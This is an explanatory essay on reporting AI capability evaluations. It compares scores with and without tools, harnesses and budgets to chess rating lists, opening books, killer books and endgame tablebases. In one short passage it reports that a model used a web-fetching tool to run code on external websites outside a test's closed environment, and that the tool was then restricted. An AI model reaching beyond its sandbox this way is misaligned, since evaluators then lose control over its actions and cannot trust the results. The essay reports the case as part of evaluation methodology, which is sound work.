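# Reporting Tools, Memory and Computation in AI Capability Evaluations

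## What a capability score measures

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published two scores for Claude Fable 5.1 on Chartography. This test has 100 tasks in reading specialised charts, such as wind roses, candlestick charts and the survival curves of medical trials. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model scored 42.6% when it received only the image, and 86.2% when it could also crop the image and run code on it. The questions and the reasoning effort were the same in both cases.

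A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers and regulators use the results to judge whether a system is safe to release, and companies use them to judge whether it can take over a task. Some laws also rely on them. For example, several provisions of the EU's AI Act involve benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule (Carro, Mester and colleagues, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, 2025). In many earlier evaluations, an evaluator asked a question, the model answered and a judge marked the answer. Models now search the web, run programs and keep notes over many steps, so their scores depend on which of these the evaluator allowed. Readers often cannot tell what was allowed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that scores are usually published with the model's name but no description of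 the rest of the setup.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text in response to an input. To make it act, engineers use software called a harness to run it in a loop, and the model running this way is called an agent. At each turn, the harness assembles a prompt from the task description, standing instructions, a list of available tools and a record of the steps so far. The model writes a reply, which the harness parses as a final answer, a tool request or a malformed string. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

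The record grows with every turn, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. On a long task, the harness therefore has to drop or summarise earlier steps, which engineers call compaction. The loop ends when the model gives its final answer or a stopping rule cuts it off. Anthropic allowed at most 500 actions per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a desktop computer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, it capped each run at a million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

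### The score as a function of its conditions

All of this can go into one expression:

score = f(model, harness, affordances, budget, task set)

Affordances are the resources and opportunities for action that the system has during the test, such as a search tool or stored notes. The budget is the limit on tokens, attempts, clock time or money. The task set includes the rule for marking answers. Carro and colleagues similarly separate a system's identity (its architecture, parameters and version) from its "operational context" (its means of access, settings, tools, inference budget and hardware). The terms overlap somewhat, since a search tool is an affordance but the harness controls how much of each search result reaches the model.

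An evaluator can measure what one resource contributes by running a test with and without it and subtracting one score from the other, a procedure called ablation. The difference holds only for the model, harness, budget and tasks in that experiment. Anthropic published scores with and without tools for three of its models on Chartography and on GDP.pdf, a test of 100 questions about dense professional documents. The tools were much the same on both tests: a workspace for running code and a tool for cropping images.

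| Model | Chartography, no tools | Chartography, tools | GDP.pdf, no tools | GDP.pdf, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 82.7% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 83.4% | 85.5% |

The effect of tools varies by model and benchmark, so subtracting a fixed number from a score can't correct for them. The tools added 43.6 points to Fable 5.1's score on Chartography and 53.4 to Opus 5's, which narrowed the gap between the two models from 13 points to about 3. The same kind of tools made almost no difference to Fable 5.1's score on GDP.pdf. It ranked first of the three models on that benchmark without tools and last with them, but the margins are small enough that the change in order may be due to chance.

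The harness also affects the score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites one model that reached 45.9% on a software-engineering test in a standard harness and 55.4% in its developer's own. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, found a median spread of 8.6 points when the same model ran in five harnesses.

Whether a resource inflates a score or its absence hides a capability depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Every capability claim assumes some conditions, even if they are unstated. A score is inflated if a resource lifts it above what the system would achieve under those conditions, and it hides capability if a missing or restricted resource holds it below that level. For example, Fable 5.1's scores of 86.2% and 42.6% are both correct measurements. But 86.2% is inflated if the claim is that the model can read an unfamiliar chart from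 the image alone, and 42.6% is much too low if the claim is about what the model can get out of a chart with ordinary software.

Sometimes a score understates what a model can do because of a setting that few readers would think to ask about. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes the plainest case, a limit on reply length that stops the model before it reaches its answer. The marking software then records a failure on a task that the model might have finished with a higher limit. Inflated scores can be just as hard to spot. For example, an agent with web access may find the test's answers online. This is one form of contamination, a rise in score because the answers were in the training data or available during the test.

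### Ceiling, comparison and product claims

A ceiling claim is about the most a system can do with strong resources. Safety decisions tend to need such claims because a malicious user will not stop at the default settings. The evaluator should supply the best credible harness, tools and budget, and put real effort into drawing out the system's best performance, a process called elicitation. A success shows that the system can do the task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with that set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators report a result as a lower bound if performance is still rising with the budget.

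A comparison claim states that one system does better than another under the same conditions. To test it, the evaluator changes only the model and keeps the harness, affordances, budget and task set fixed. Keeping these resources the same matters more than making them strong, and the conclusion depends on them. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares such a test to a wind tunnel, which shows engineers how two wings perform in the same airflow but not necessarily in others. A shared harness may also suit one model better than another, so OpenAI's playbook allows a fixed set of standard harnesses, chosen in advance, instead of a single one.

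A product claim concerns the complete system that users receive, including the developer's harness, tools and safeguards. Zhu and colleagues use motor racing to illustrate how this differs from a comparison of models. Testing an engine on a bench and timing a car on a track are both valid measurements, but a faster lap may be due to the driver or the tyres rather than the engine. Similarly, if two models score 62 and 58 in a shared set-up, the difference supports a conclusion about the models. If each model ran inside an agent that its developer had tuned for it, the scores compare the agents.

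Whether a Chartography score should include tool use depends on the claim it supports. Surge AI, the company behind the test, has published scores for OpenAI and Google models that ran without tools. A comparison with those scores must use Fable 5.1's score without tools, 42.6%, because its 86.2% score also reflects the work of the cropping tool and the code. A claim about the model's ceiling must use the score with tools, since 42.6% would be misleading. For a claim about a product, the right score depends on whether its users get such tools.

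Safeguards sharpen the distinction between claims about a model's maximum capability and claims about the public product. Anthropic released one model in two forms with identical weights (the numbers set by training). Claude Fable 5.1 is the public version, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5.1 to show the underlying capability and for Fable 5.1 to show what the public gets. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of up to two points, so the gap is only about twice its own standard error and its exact size is uncertain.

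A product's score can include another model's work. On Toolathlon, a test of office and web tasks, Fable 5.1's safeguards intervened in 11 of 324 trials, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over part or all of the task. Anthropic counted those trials towards Fable 5.1's score of 77.8%. That is right for a claim about the product, since the run used the production set-up, but it makes the score harder to compare with that of Claude Opus 5, which scored 80.6% with the safeguards and the substitute model switched off.

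### Affordances and three senses of capability

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, makes affordances central to its account of how auditors should examine AI systems. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, published it in November 2023. The framework defines available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that a system has, with internet access as the standard example. It then distinguishes three senses in which a system may be capable of something.

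- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot whose files sit unused in storage is still absolutely capable of conversation.
- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it currently has. A system that could browse the web but has no connection is not contextually capable of browsing.
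- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever the system could do with further affordances that it can obtain from where it is. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse to an online calculator, has six-digit addition within reach.

More affordances expand a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but do not change its absolute capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which adopts the definition, says that a system's capabilities have an absolute limit and that its affordances partly determine how close it comes to that limit in a given setting.

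An "absolute" capability can depend on tools. Under the framework's definition, six-digit addition with a calculator is an absolute capability, because a calculator belongs to some hypothetical set of affordances. A test without tools therefore measures contextual capability in a sparse setting, not absolute capability. A ceiling claim concerns something close to absolute capability, which no finite series of tests can establish, because nobody can try every set of resources.

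Reachable capability matters most with agents, which can sometimes obtain more resources than the evaluator meant to give them. While preparing its runs of Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic found that a model could use a web-fetching tool to run its own code on external websites, outside the test's closed environment. Anthropic then restricted the tool to addresses that had already appeared in the conversation.

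Sharkey and colleagues treat standing instructions and attached databases as parts of the system, and use "affordance" only for what surrounds it. A wider definition is more practical for testing. Under this definition, an affordance is any resource or opportunity for action that the system has during a test, including stored notes and extra computing time. An evaluator can add or remove all of these without retraining the model. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, instead uses "affordances" for a system's components and design and "capabilities" for actions such as running code.

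A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions, which may differ from what it did in one test. Sharkey and colleagues also distinguish capability from propensity, the tendency to show one behaviour rather than another. A model that refuses a task fails, even if it could have completed the task.

### Chess programs and the Elo scale

Testers of chess programs have dealt with the same difficulty for much longer, and have published rating lists based on fixed playing conditions since the 1980s. A chess program chooses its move by searching through the legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each line by estimating who stands better. In most of today's strongest programs, this function is a neural network. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming that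 each side picks its best option, and plays the move that leads to the best result. It skips lines that cannot affect the choice. Most programs search to a shallow depth first and then go deeper until their time runs out, so a faster computer or more time usually leads to better moves.

The program may also use an opening book, which is a stored set of opening moves that it plays without calculating, and an endgame tablebase, which stores the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left. Different orders of moves often lead to the same position, so the program keeps positions it has already analysed in a memory called the hash table to avoid repeating the work. It may also calculate during the opponent's turn, which is called pondering or, in older sources, permanent brain. The search and the evaluation function correspond roughly to the model in an AI test. The book, the tablebases,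 the hash table and pondering are affordances, and the time limit is the budget.

Chess players and programs receive ratings on the Elo scale, which Arpad Elo, a physicist, devised for human players. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score = 1/(1+10^(-d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. For a lead of 70 points, the exponent is -70/400, or -0.175, and 10 to that power is about 0.668. The expected score is 1/1.668, or about 60% of the points. In a match of 100 games, that might mean 40 wins, 40 draws and 20 losses. Conversely, if two copies of a program play each other and the copy with an extra resource takes 60% of the points, the resource is worth about 70 Elo under the conditions of that match. Only rating differences affect the predictions, so adding 100 points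 to every rating would leave each prediction unchanged.

Some AI tests also use this scale. In GDPval-AA v2, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rates models through blind comparisons of their work on professional tasks. In September 2026, Fable 5.1 held the top two places on the leaderboard, with 1853 at the highest effort setting and 1835 at the one below. This 18-point lead is within the margin of error, and under the standard formula it predicts that the higher setting will win about 53% of comparisons between the two. The lower setting used about a quarter fewer output tokens.

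## How chess rating lists fix the conditions of play

The publisher of a chess rating list must first decide what each program may use. Two groups of hobbyists made nearly opposite decisions. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, its Swedish initials) started its list in 1984 and rated chess programs as a buyer would run them at home. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) date from 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. CCRL's testers try to rate only the engine, the part of a chess program that calculates moves.

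### CCRL: the engine alone

In a CCRL game, both engines take their first moves from an opening book that the tester has picked. Any generic book is allowed, as long as it stops after at most 12 moves by each side and every engine in the match uses the same one. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the software behind the lists, explained that one person working alone could use a single book for everything, but in a large team everyone has preferences. The group therefore agreed that a book must be short and general, "not tuned to any particular engine". Such a book gives the engines a variety of starting positions without giving either a prepared advantage.

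If an engine has its own opening book, the tester deletes the book or switches it off. If neither is possible, the engine cannot enter.

Testers turn off pondering. They also turn off learning, which lets some programs store information from earlier games and use it in later ones. If an engine already has learning files, the tester makes them read-only. All engines in a match get hash tables of the same size, either 128 or 256 megabytes, except that the size doubles for an engine running on two processors and quadruples for one running on four. An engine that has trouble with the chosen size may use less. Testers allow endgame tablebases for up to four or five pieces. The time limit on the main list is the equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes on a reference computer.

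These rules leave some differences in place. CCRL lets an engine spread its search over several processors if it can, and Kryukov regarded this as the engine's own advantage, which its rating should reflect. Programmers have to write the code for a parallel search, but they also put work into opening books. CCRL treats parallel search as part of the engine and opening books as extras. This distinction is reasonable, since a parallel search improves the engine's calculation while a book replaces it, but other testers could choose a different one.

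The limits have also changed slightly. CCRL (2026) headed its 16 May list for blitz (fast games) "Ponder off, General book up to 12 moves, up to 6 piece EGTB". EGTB stands for endgame tablebases, and the six-piece limit is one or two pieces higher than in the older rules.

### SSDF: the program as sold

SSDF described its methods in a set of questions and answers from about 1995. Its members tested programs at home on their own computers, at 40 moves in two hours. If a program came with several opening books, they used its "tournament library". They took the other settings from the manual or asked the programmer. SSDF doubted that openings mattered as much as programmers thought, but wanted the best settings anyway, because otherwise someone would blame the testers for a bad result. It disliked books tuned against particular rivals but saw no practical way to ban them.

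Each program had a computer to itself. SSDF refused to run two programs on one PC under Windows, because neither could then ponder while the other was calculating. The two machines usually had the same amount of memory, but SSDF did not require this because its members' PCs differed too much for it to enforce a standard.

The approach was much the same nearly thirty years later. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) explains that the testers waited to rate the program Rebel until it could ponder and use several processors, as the other programs on their newest hardware could. Rebel then played with its own book, by Jeroen Noomen, and the commentary credited its rating of 3544 to the combination of program and book. Arasan and Wasp also used their own books.

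However, SSDF no longer tested every entry "as sold". The testers gave Lc0, an engine that runs a neural network on a graphics card, a free opening book by Sedat Canbaz. For Stockfish 16, they used one by Fauzi Dabat, as Lars Sandin (2023) reported in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*. Those ratings are for combinations of engine and book that SSDF chose.

| Condition | CCRL | SSDF |
|---|---|---|
| What the list rates | The engine alone | The program as its owner would run it |
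| Opening book | Generic, at most 12 moves per side, the same for every engine in a match | The program's own tournament book; for some engines in 2023, a book the testers chose |
| Engine's own book | Off; no entry if this is impossible | On |
| Pondering | Off | On |
| Computers | No requirement for two | One for each program |
| Hash table | Equal size, with more for engines on several processors | No fixed standard |
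| Tablebases | Four or five pieces; up to six on the blitz list in 2026 | Up to six pieces by 2020 |
| Learning | Off | On, according to forum users |
| Time limit | Equivalent of 40 moves in 15 minutes; faster on the blitz list | 40 moves in two hours, then 20 moves an hour |
| Usual match | 30 games | 20 games in 1995, mostly 40 in 2023 |

The time limit and the tablebases in the SSDF column come partly from *The SSDF Chess Engine Rating List, 2020-12* (2020).

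Testers can also combine these rules differently. The Chessprogramming wiki describes IPON, which ran from 2009 to 2019, as the first engine-only list with pondering on. The Chess Engines Grand Tournament (CEGT) uses generic books and no learning, much like CCRL, but keeps games with pondering in a separate list, which held 503,250 games by December 2023 (CEGT, 2023). Readers can therefore see which condition a rating belongs to, but they cannot attribute differences between the two lists to pondering alone if the time limits also differ.

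TCEC, an online championship for engines, controls the openings more tightly than CCRL does. For the final of its 27th season, the organisers chose the exact opening lines, which averaged 8.6 moves. Most of these lines gave one side a large advantage, so a program using its own book would probably have avoided them.

### Which regime measures real strength?

In *Question to all testers*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, Jim Walker argued against CCRL's approach. He said that nobody who entered a favourite program in a tournament for prize money would impose "all the silly limitations" that testers do, and asked why testers run programs under conditions the programs were not designed for.

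Graham Banks, a CCRL tester, replied that Walker had described two different situations. He said that people in a tournament look for every little advantage, while CCRL's testers want to know how strong an engine is without its own book or learning, because each gives some engines an advantage over others. Banks added that pondering makes little difference to relative ratings, and that testers with a single processor do not have the option.

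The argument came up again when SSDF moved to an eight-core processor. The forum user attakinski, in *In case you missed it*, called its list the best there is, with pondering, learning and opening books all turned on. A critic objected that opening books distort a fair competition. Ed Schröder, who wrote the engine Rebel, answered that a book is an essential part of a chess program, because the programmer uses it to decide which openings suit the program best. Mark Lefler, a developer of the engine Komodo, compared writing a better book to improving the evaluation function. Both make a program stronger, and neither is unfair if the opponent may do the same. Human players may also rely on openings they have memorised.

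The same critic accepted tablebases, arguing that they provide equal conditions for all, but Schröder pointed out that only some programs have them. This makes it hard to defend CCRL's rules as simply fair, since CCRL also allows tablebases and several processors, and not every engine can use them.

Lefler's comparison shows that a good opening book is a legitimate source of strength, but not that every rating should include it. Dann Corbit, also in *In case you missed it*, argued that the right rating depends on what the reader wants to do. SSDF measured the strength a buyer would get by running the program as it came, on the same hardware, which is the relevant figure for someone who plays online with a computer. Corbit analysed positions with the book turned off, so the CCRL and CEGT ratings were more relevant to him. Another user, Mike S., made a similar point in reply to Walker, arguing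 that ordinary players want help in the openings they play themselves, whatever openings the engine prefers.

Corbit's answer settles most of the dispute. CCRL's rules support a comparison claim about engines, and SSDF's rules support a product claim about complete programs. Neither list supports a full ceiling claim. SSDF came closer because it let programs use their strongest settings, but it fell short because it ran them on ordinary PCs.

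The two also differ in how much time and hardware each game takes. A game at SSDF's time limit lasts at least five hours, by attakinski's estimate, and occupies two computers. SSDF's list of December 2023 drew on 164,540 games from almost forty years of testing. The CCRL blitz list had 1,961,809 games by May 2026, mainly because its games are much shorter. *SSDF* (2012), a blog post, praised the Swedish method as the closest to the conditions humans play under, but noted that it needed too many resources to produce statistically significant results quickly.

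Rating lists also ban pondering partly to save processor time. In another TalkChess thread, *pondering*, IWB called the ban a makeshift for people with single-processor computers who wanted rating lists with a lot of games, and insisted that "A real tournament should be ponder on". The programmer H. G. Muller replied that someone who runs matches between engines can always make better use of a second processor by playing another game on it.

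### How to read a list entry

CCRL prints the rules on pondering, books, tablebases and time above each rating list. In the CCRL blitz list of May 2026, the first entry is Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors, rated 3792, plus or minus 10 points. The row also gives the number of games it played (3,086), its score (62.2%), the average strength of its opponents and the share of draws. Another column gives an 83.3% likelihood that Stockfish is stronger than the next engine, Torch v4, which is rated seven points lower.

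SSDF's entries name the hardware as well as the program, so Arasan 23.4 appears twice in Sandin's list, at 3523 on the newer computer and 3444 on the older one. Although SSDF counts the opening book as part of the program, the table has no column for it, and readers have to look it up in the commentary underneath.

The margin of error is a 95% range. In SSDF's example, Genius 3.0 had a rating of 2440 and a range of 2391 to 2494. On average, one rating in twenty will lie outside its range, so a list of 60 programs probably has three wrong ratings, and nobody knows which ones. SSDF also warned that two equally strong programs can produce a result of 28–12 in one series of 40 games and 12–28 in the next.

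The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of games. In December 2023, it was about 49 points for Stockfish 16 after 200 games and about 26 for an older version of Lc0 after 780, nearly four times as many. Early leads can shrink as programs play more games. Lc0 0.29.0 became the first program to pass 3600 on SSDF's list in May 2023, with 3610 after 297 games. By December it had played 600 games and its rating was 3586, and its lead over Stockfish had dropped from 40 points to 4.

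This margin accounts only for chance error. A well-tuned opening book or an unusual set of opponents may shift a program's rating without widening the margin. One critic in the thread with attakinski complained that Komodo 11.01 had earned its SSDF rating in 320 games against mostly outdated programs, including two earlier versions of itself.

Ratings from different lists do not share a scale. Only rating differences matter, so each group has to choose its own starting level. SSDF set its level with several hundred games against human players in Sweden, and estimated that American ratings ran about 150 points higher than Swedish ones. Even lists by the same group can differ widely. Banks (2025), in *The latest CCRL update (6th December 2025)*, gives Stockfish 17.1 ratings of 4081, 3845 and 3797 on three lists for chess variants with rearranged starting positions. These ratings do not mean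 that Stockfish is 284 points better at the first variant than at the third.

The gaps between programs also differ from list to list, so adding a constant to one list would not make it match another. On SSDF's list of December 2023, Dragon Komodo 3.3 was 223 points ahead of Chiron 5.01, which predicts a score of about 78% for Dragon. On CCRL's blitz list of May 2026, the same version of Dragon was 388 points ahead of Chiron 5, which predicts about 90%. The lists differ in time limits, books, pondering and opponents, and the ratings don't show how much each contributed. Banks advises readers to consult several lists for a more accurate picture of an engine. They can check whether it ranks high under different conditions, but subtracting ratings is valid only within a list.

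### Where agent tests differ

Chess rating lists compare players with each other, whereas most agent tests score a system on a set of tasks. If every engine on a list got twice as much time, they would all play better, but their average rating would not have to change. The effect of a resource that all the players share can therefore go unnoticed in chess ratings, but it shows directly in task scores, as the effect of tools did on Chartography. A percentage score also has a maximum, while a chess rating can keep rising as long as the program beats its rivals. Tests that use Elo ratings, such as GDPval-AA, are closer to chess in both respects.

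Chess games from 1984 and 2023 also follow the same rules, even though the computers and tablebases have changed. SSDF could so keep old machines' games in its calculation, which made the ratings more stable, while leaving those machines out of its printed list. The tasks in agent tests do change, because their designers release new versions, websites that an agent visits may be different a month later, and answers may appear online. Reports should therefore give the task version and test date with an agent's score, in addition to the conditions that a chess list prints.

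Finally, an engine can play a full game without a book, tablebases or pondering, but an agent often cannot act without tools. Models can be scored on Chartography without tools only because they can answer by looking at a chart. A model cannot attempt the tasks in Terminal-Bench without a command line, so evaluators cannot isolate it in the way that CCRL isolates an engine. They can still borrow CCRL's treatment of openings, in which the tester disables the developer's own book and gives every engine the same generic one. For agents, the evaluator would choose a standard set of tools, and the score would always include the effect of that choice.

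## Opening books and endgame tablebases

Opening books and endgame tablebases let a chess program look up an answer instead of calculating it. They are the closest equivalent in computer chess to the reference material that an agent may consult during a test.

An opening book is a file of positions with one or more replies stored for each. Before every move, the program checks whether the current position is in the file. If it is, the program immediately plays one of the stored replies, often chosen at random. At the first position that is not in the file, the program is "out of book" and has to search for its own moves. By then it may have a better position than it could have reached by searching, and it still has nearly all its thinking time.

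Kryukov (2006), in *Re: Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL)*, argued for testing engines without their own books because an engine does not think while it is playing from its book; the person who made the book has already made the decisions. He also thought that a book's quality depends more directly on money than an engine's does. Tord Romstad, an engine programmer, replied that money would improve his engine too, since he could quit his job and buy a dozen computers for testing. That is a fair answer to the point about money, but it does not address Kryukov's argument about what the program does during the game.

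### Killer books and repeated games

A book can also exploit a particular opponent. Chess programs of the 1990s often chose the same move whenever they reached the same position. Someone who found a position in which a rival program made a mistake could store the moves that led there, followed by the moves that took advantage of the mistake. Programmers called this practice "cooking" and the resulting book a "killer book".

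In *The MCHESS5 computer killer book*, Schröder (October 1996) accused the makers of a rival program, MChess Pro 5, of doing this on a large scale. Marty Hirsch wrote the program, and Sandro Necchi wrote its opening book. MChess Pro 5 stood second on SSDF's list with 2418 points. Schröder had played it against three leading competitors on identical computers, at SSDF's time limit. The ratings predicted nearly even matches.

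| Opponent | SSDF rating | Score the ratings predict for MChess 5 | Schröder's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius 3 | 2420 | 50% | 7.5–2.5 (75%) |
| Rebel 6 | 2415 | 50% | 13–1 (93%) |
| Hiarcs 3 | 2380 | 55% | 19–0 (100%) |

Schröder later explained that the 19 games against Hiarcs were only those in which MChess played White. This selection favors MChess, but White's usual advantage is far too small to explain 19 wins in a row.

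In one game, Genius castled into a lost position against MChess on move 11. MChess kept playing stored moves until move 19 and announced a forced mate as soon as it began to calculate. In its games against Hiarcs, MChess evaluated its position as between 1 and 14 pawns ahead when its book ran out. In six of those games the book lasted until move 35, by which time MChess was more than seven pawns up.

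Hirsch denied hunting for other programs' mistakes and said his team prepared only lines it believed were strong. This is hard to reconcile with a stored line that continues for eight moves after a losing blunder. He and Necchi were more persuasive when they said their rivals also prepared. According to Hirsch, the Genius team had brought a killer book to a play-off in Paderborn. MChess ran out of stored moves at move 11 and Genius at move 22, but MChess won the game.

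SSDF's rules made a killer book more valuable. Testers counted every game, even if they could see that it would duplicate an earlier one, so a single prepared win could score several times in one match. SSDF argued that a program that kept losing the same game was at fault, and that a program was as likely to repeat a win as a loss. The second argument holds for programs that repeat games by accident, but a killer book's author has picked lines that win.

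Goran Grottling, who had started the list, estimated MChess's gain by removing its 170 games against Genius 2, Genius 3, Rebel 6 and Hiarcs 3 and recalculating the ratings. MChess dropped from 2418 to 2386, and from second place to ninth. Hirsch had said that preparation mattered less than people might expect, because a rating rested on hundreds of games against at least twenty opponents. Schröder had put the gain at 100 points or more. Grottling's estimate of 32 points is closer to Hirsch's view, and only slightly more than the margin of error. But only 40 points separated the first nine programs, so even a small gain could change which program looked best to a buyer.

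Schröder thought 32 points was too low, because the prepared lines also worked against other programs. The figure could also be too high, because removing any program's best results will lower its rating, even if those results were partly luck. A cleaner ablation would replay the same matches with MChess using a neutral book.

Mark Uniacke, who wrote Hiarcs, pointed to a different sign of preparation. In SSDF's own matches, MChess 5 beat Hiarcs 3 by 16.5 to 3.5 but lost by 6.5 to 13.5 to Hiarcs 4, which had a larger and more varied book. Taken at face value, these results put Hiarcs 4 nearly 400 points above Hiarcs 3, but the difference on SSDF's full list was 12 points. Berger (1996), in *Fritz 4 and the SSDF*, had noticed the same swing a few months earlier. He argued that killer books hide a program's true strength until newer programs arrive with lines prepared against it and its rating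 falls.

### Remedies for killer books

Schröder wanted SSDF to ignore duplicate games. By his count, that would have reduced the 19–0 result to 2–0, although in his own records MChess left its book in at least nine different ways. Grottling objected that the change would remove losses as well as wins. If half of all games were repeats, a 12–8 result would become 6–4. The percentage would stay the same, but the margin of error on MChess's rating would grow from about 28 points to 45.

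His objection assumes that repeats are spread evenly over all matches, but a killer book concentrates them in a few. Suppose a program scores 50% in 180 games against opponents of its own strength, then beats one more such opponent 19–0. It now has 109 points from 199 games, which puts it about 33 rating points above its opponents. If the last match counts as 2–0, the lead is only about 4 rating points. Evaluators who run an agent several times on each task have a similar problem, since ten successes on one memorised task are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

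SSDF preferred to dilute the effect by matching each program with as many opponents as possible, including old ones. A programmer tuning a book would probably not have "all the software that's hiding in the closets" of SSDF's members. This works for obscure old programs, but well-known ones are the easiest targets for a killer book because nobody will update them. Schröder expected new releases to keep gaining points from Genius 3 and Hiarcs 3 for that reason.

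Chris Whittington, another programmer, thought that programs should defend themselves by learning to avoid openings in which they had lost. His own program, which did this, would lose to a prepared MChess line, find a way out and then win five or six games in a row. But this defense could not help versions already on the market that were unable to learn.

Other participants wanted to change the test. Garby Leon, who had just bought Rebel 8, suggested competitions in which every program used the same standard book. Alexander Fuchs wanted testers to switch books off and start from a set of chosen positions, with each program playing both sides of each. He also wanted to keep the positions secret so that nobody could prepare for them. Some designers of AI tests now keep their questions secret for the same reason.

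A decade later, CCRL's shared generic book came close to Leon's proposal. With a shared book, an engine can no longer use a trap stored in its own opening book. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, foresaw the drawback in 1996, when he warned that set openings would weaken programs such as Genius, which played some openings very well and others poorly.

### What a tablebase adds

Nobody can tune a tablebase against a rival, because its results are exact and any two correct tables agree. In *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*, van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues note that people in computer chess see tablebases as solved puzzles, and therefore fundamentally different from opening books. People in the field had debated whether the author of an opening book should count as a member of the program's team.

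Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, a guide to a widely used table format, describes two ways the engine uses the tables. One applies while the board still has too many pieces for the tables. Stockfish searches as usual, but when a line it examines contains enough captures to reach a position in the tables, it reads the exact result instead of estimating who stands better. A tablebase can therefore influence a move well before the endgame begins.

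Once the position on the board is in the tables, Stockfish first uses them to select the moves that keep a win or draw. It then searches only those moves, so it does not reply instantly as it would from an opening book. Lookups during the search also take time, especially if the program has to read the tables from disk.

Stockfish's developers measured the gain by playing two copies of the same version against each other, one with six-piece tables and one without. Each side had ten seconds for the game plus a tenth of a second per move. The gains below come from Stockfish's *Useful data*, with margins of error of 1.3 to 1.5 points.

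| Stockfish version | Neural network | Gain from six-piece tables (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 15.8 |
| 11 | No | 15.8 |
| 12 | Yes | 7.2 |
| 13 | Yes | 11.1 |
| 14 | Yes | 7.3 |
| 15 | Yes | 2.7 |
| 17.1 | Yes | 1.3 |

The gain from tablebases halved with version 12, the first to evaluate positions with a neural network. It rose again in version 13, but little of it remained by version 15. In a 50,000-game test of version 17.1, the copy with tablebases won 13,853 games and the copy without them won 13,671, a difference small enough that the tablebases may have given no gain.

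The developers kept the tables in the computer's working memory when testing the older versions but on a fast solid-state drive for the last test, of 17.1, so slower lookups may explain part of the final drop. In the forum discussion *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, which Uski (2025) started, Jörg Oster asked whether the openings also mattered, since they gave one side a clear advantage from the start. But he thought engines had become too strong for tablebases to make a measurable difference in games.

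The gain also depends on the size of the tables and the time limit. In a tournament between copies of a development version of Stockfish 10, four-piece tables added nothing, five-piece tables added 9 points and six-piece tables added 20. In a separate match with six times as much thinking time, six-piece tables added only about 11 points. Larger tables do not seem to have restored the old gain for recent versions. Uski's *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish* reports a September 2025 test in which seven-piece tables that filled 8.5 terabytes of memory added 1.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

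Weaker programs may benefit more from tablebases. Terje Kirstihagen, who wrote the engine Weiss, reported in *Elo difference for a 5 or 6-men syzygy* that six-piece tables had added 15 to 20 Elo points when Weiss was rated about 2700. He suggested that the gain was large because Weiss had very little chess knowledge. Allowing every engine to use tablebases can therefore help lower-rated engines more than top-rated ones.

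Old measurements can mislead people after the program has changed. In the forum thread *8man Endgame Tablebases ELO gain* (2021), Ömer Faruk Tutkun called another user's figures outdated and said that the current Stockfish gained nothing from six-piece tables. Daniel Infuehr asked why the project would then publish a gain of 15 to 20 points. The measurements for versions 14 and 15, released before and after this exchange, suggest that the tables still helped, but by much less than the published figure.

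The value of a lookup resource, such as a tablebase, search tool or document collection, thus depends on what the system can already do without it, so evaluators need to measure it again for each new system. A resource that adds little on average can still help with some tasks. Stockfish's tests average over whole games, many of which never depend on a difficult endgame. For a particular six-piece position, the tablebase still gives the correct result with certainty, while the network only estimates it.

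### Knowledge stored inside the program

Besides better evaluation, the declining gain may reflect what engines' neural networks have already learned from tablebases. In *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), the forum user Guy Russo remarked that the networks' training data had included tablebase data. If so, a network may retain some of the tables' contents when a tester switches the tables off. A forum remark is weak evidence, but if it is correct, the measurements leave out whatever the network learned from the tables and could greatly understate their total contribution to the engine.

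AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, raises the same issue for openings. It had no opening book and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Critics of its matches against Stockfish could still argue that training had given it the equivalent of a book. Its network assigns a probability to each legal move before the search begins, which in a familiar opening serves much the same purpose as a book entry. DeepMind (2018) said that AlphaZero had discovered common human openings during training. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* compares the development of its opening play with the history of human opening theory. On this view, when Stockfish played without a book, only AlphaZero benefited from earlier work on the openings.

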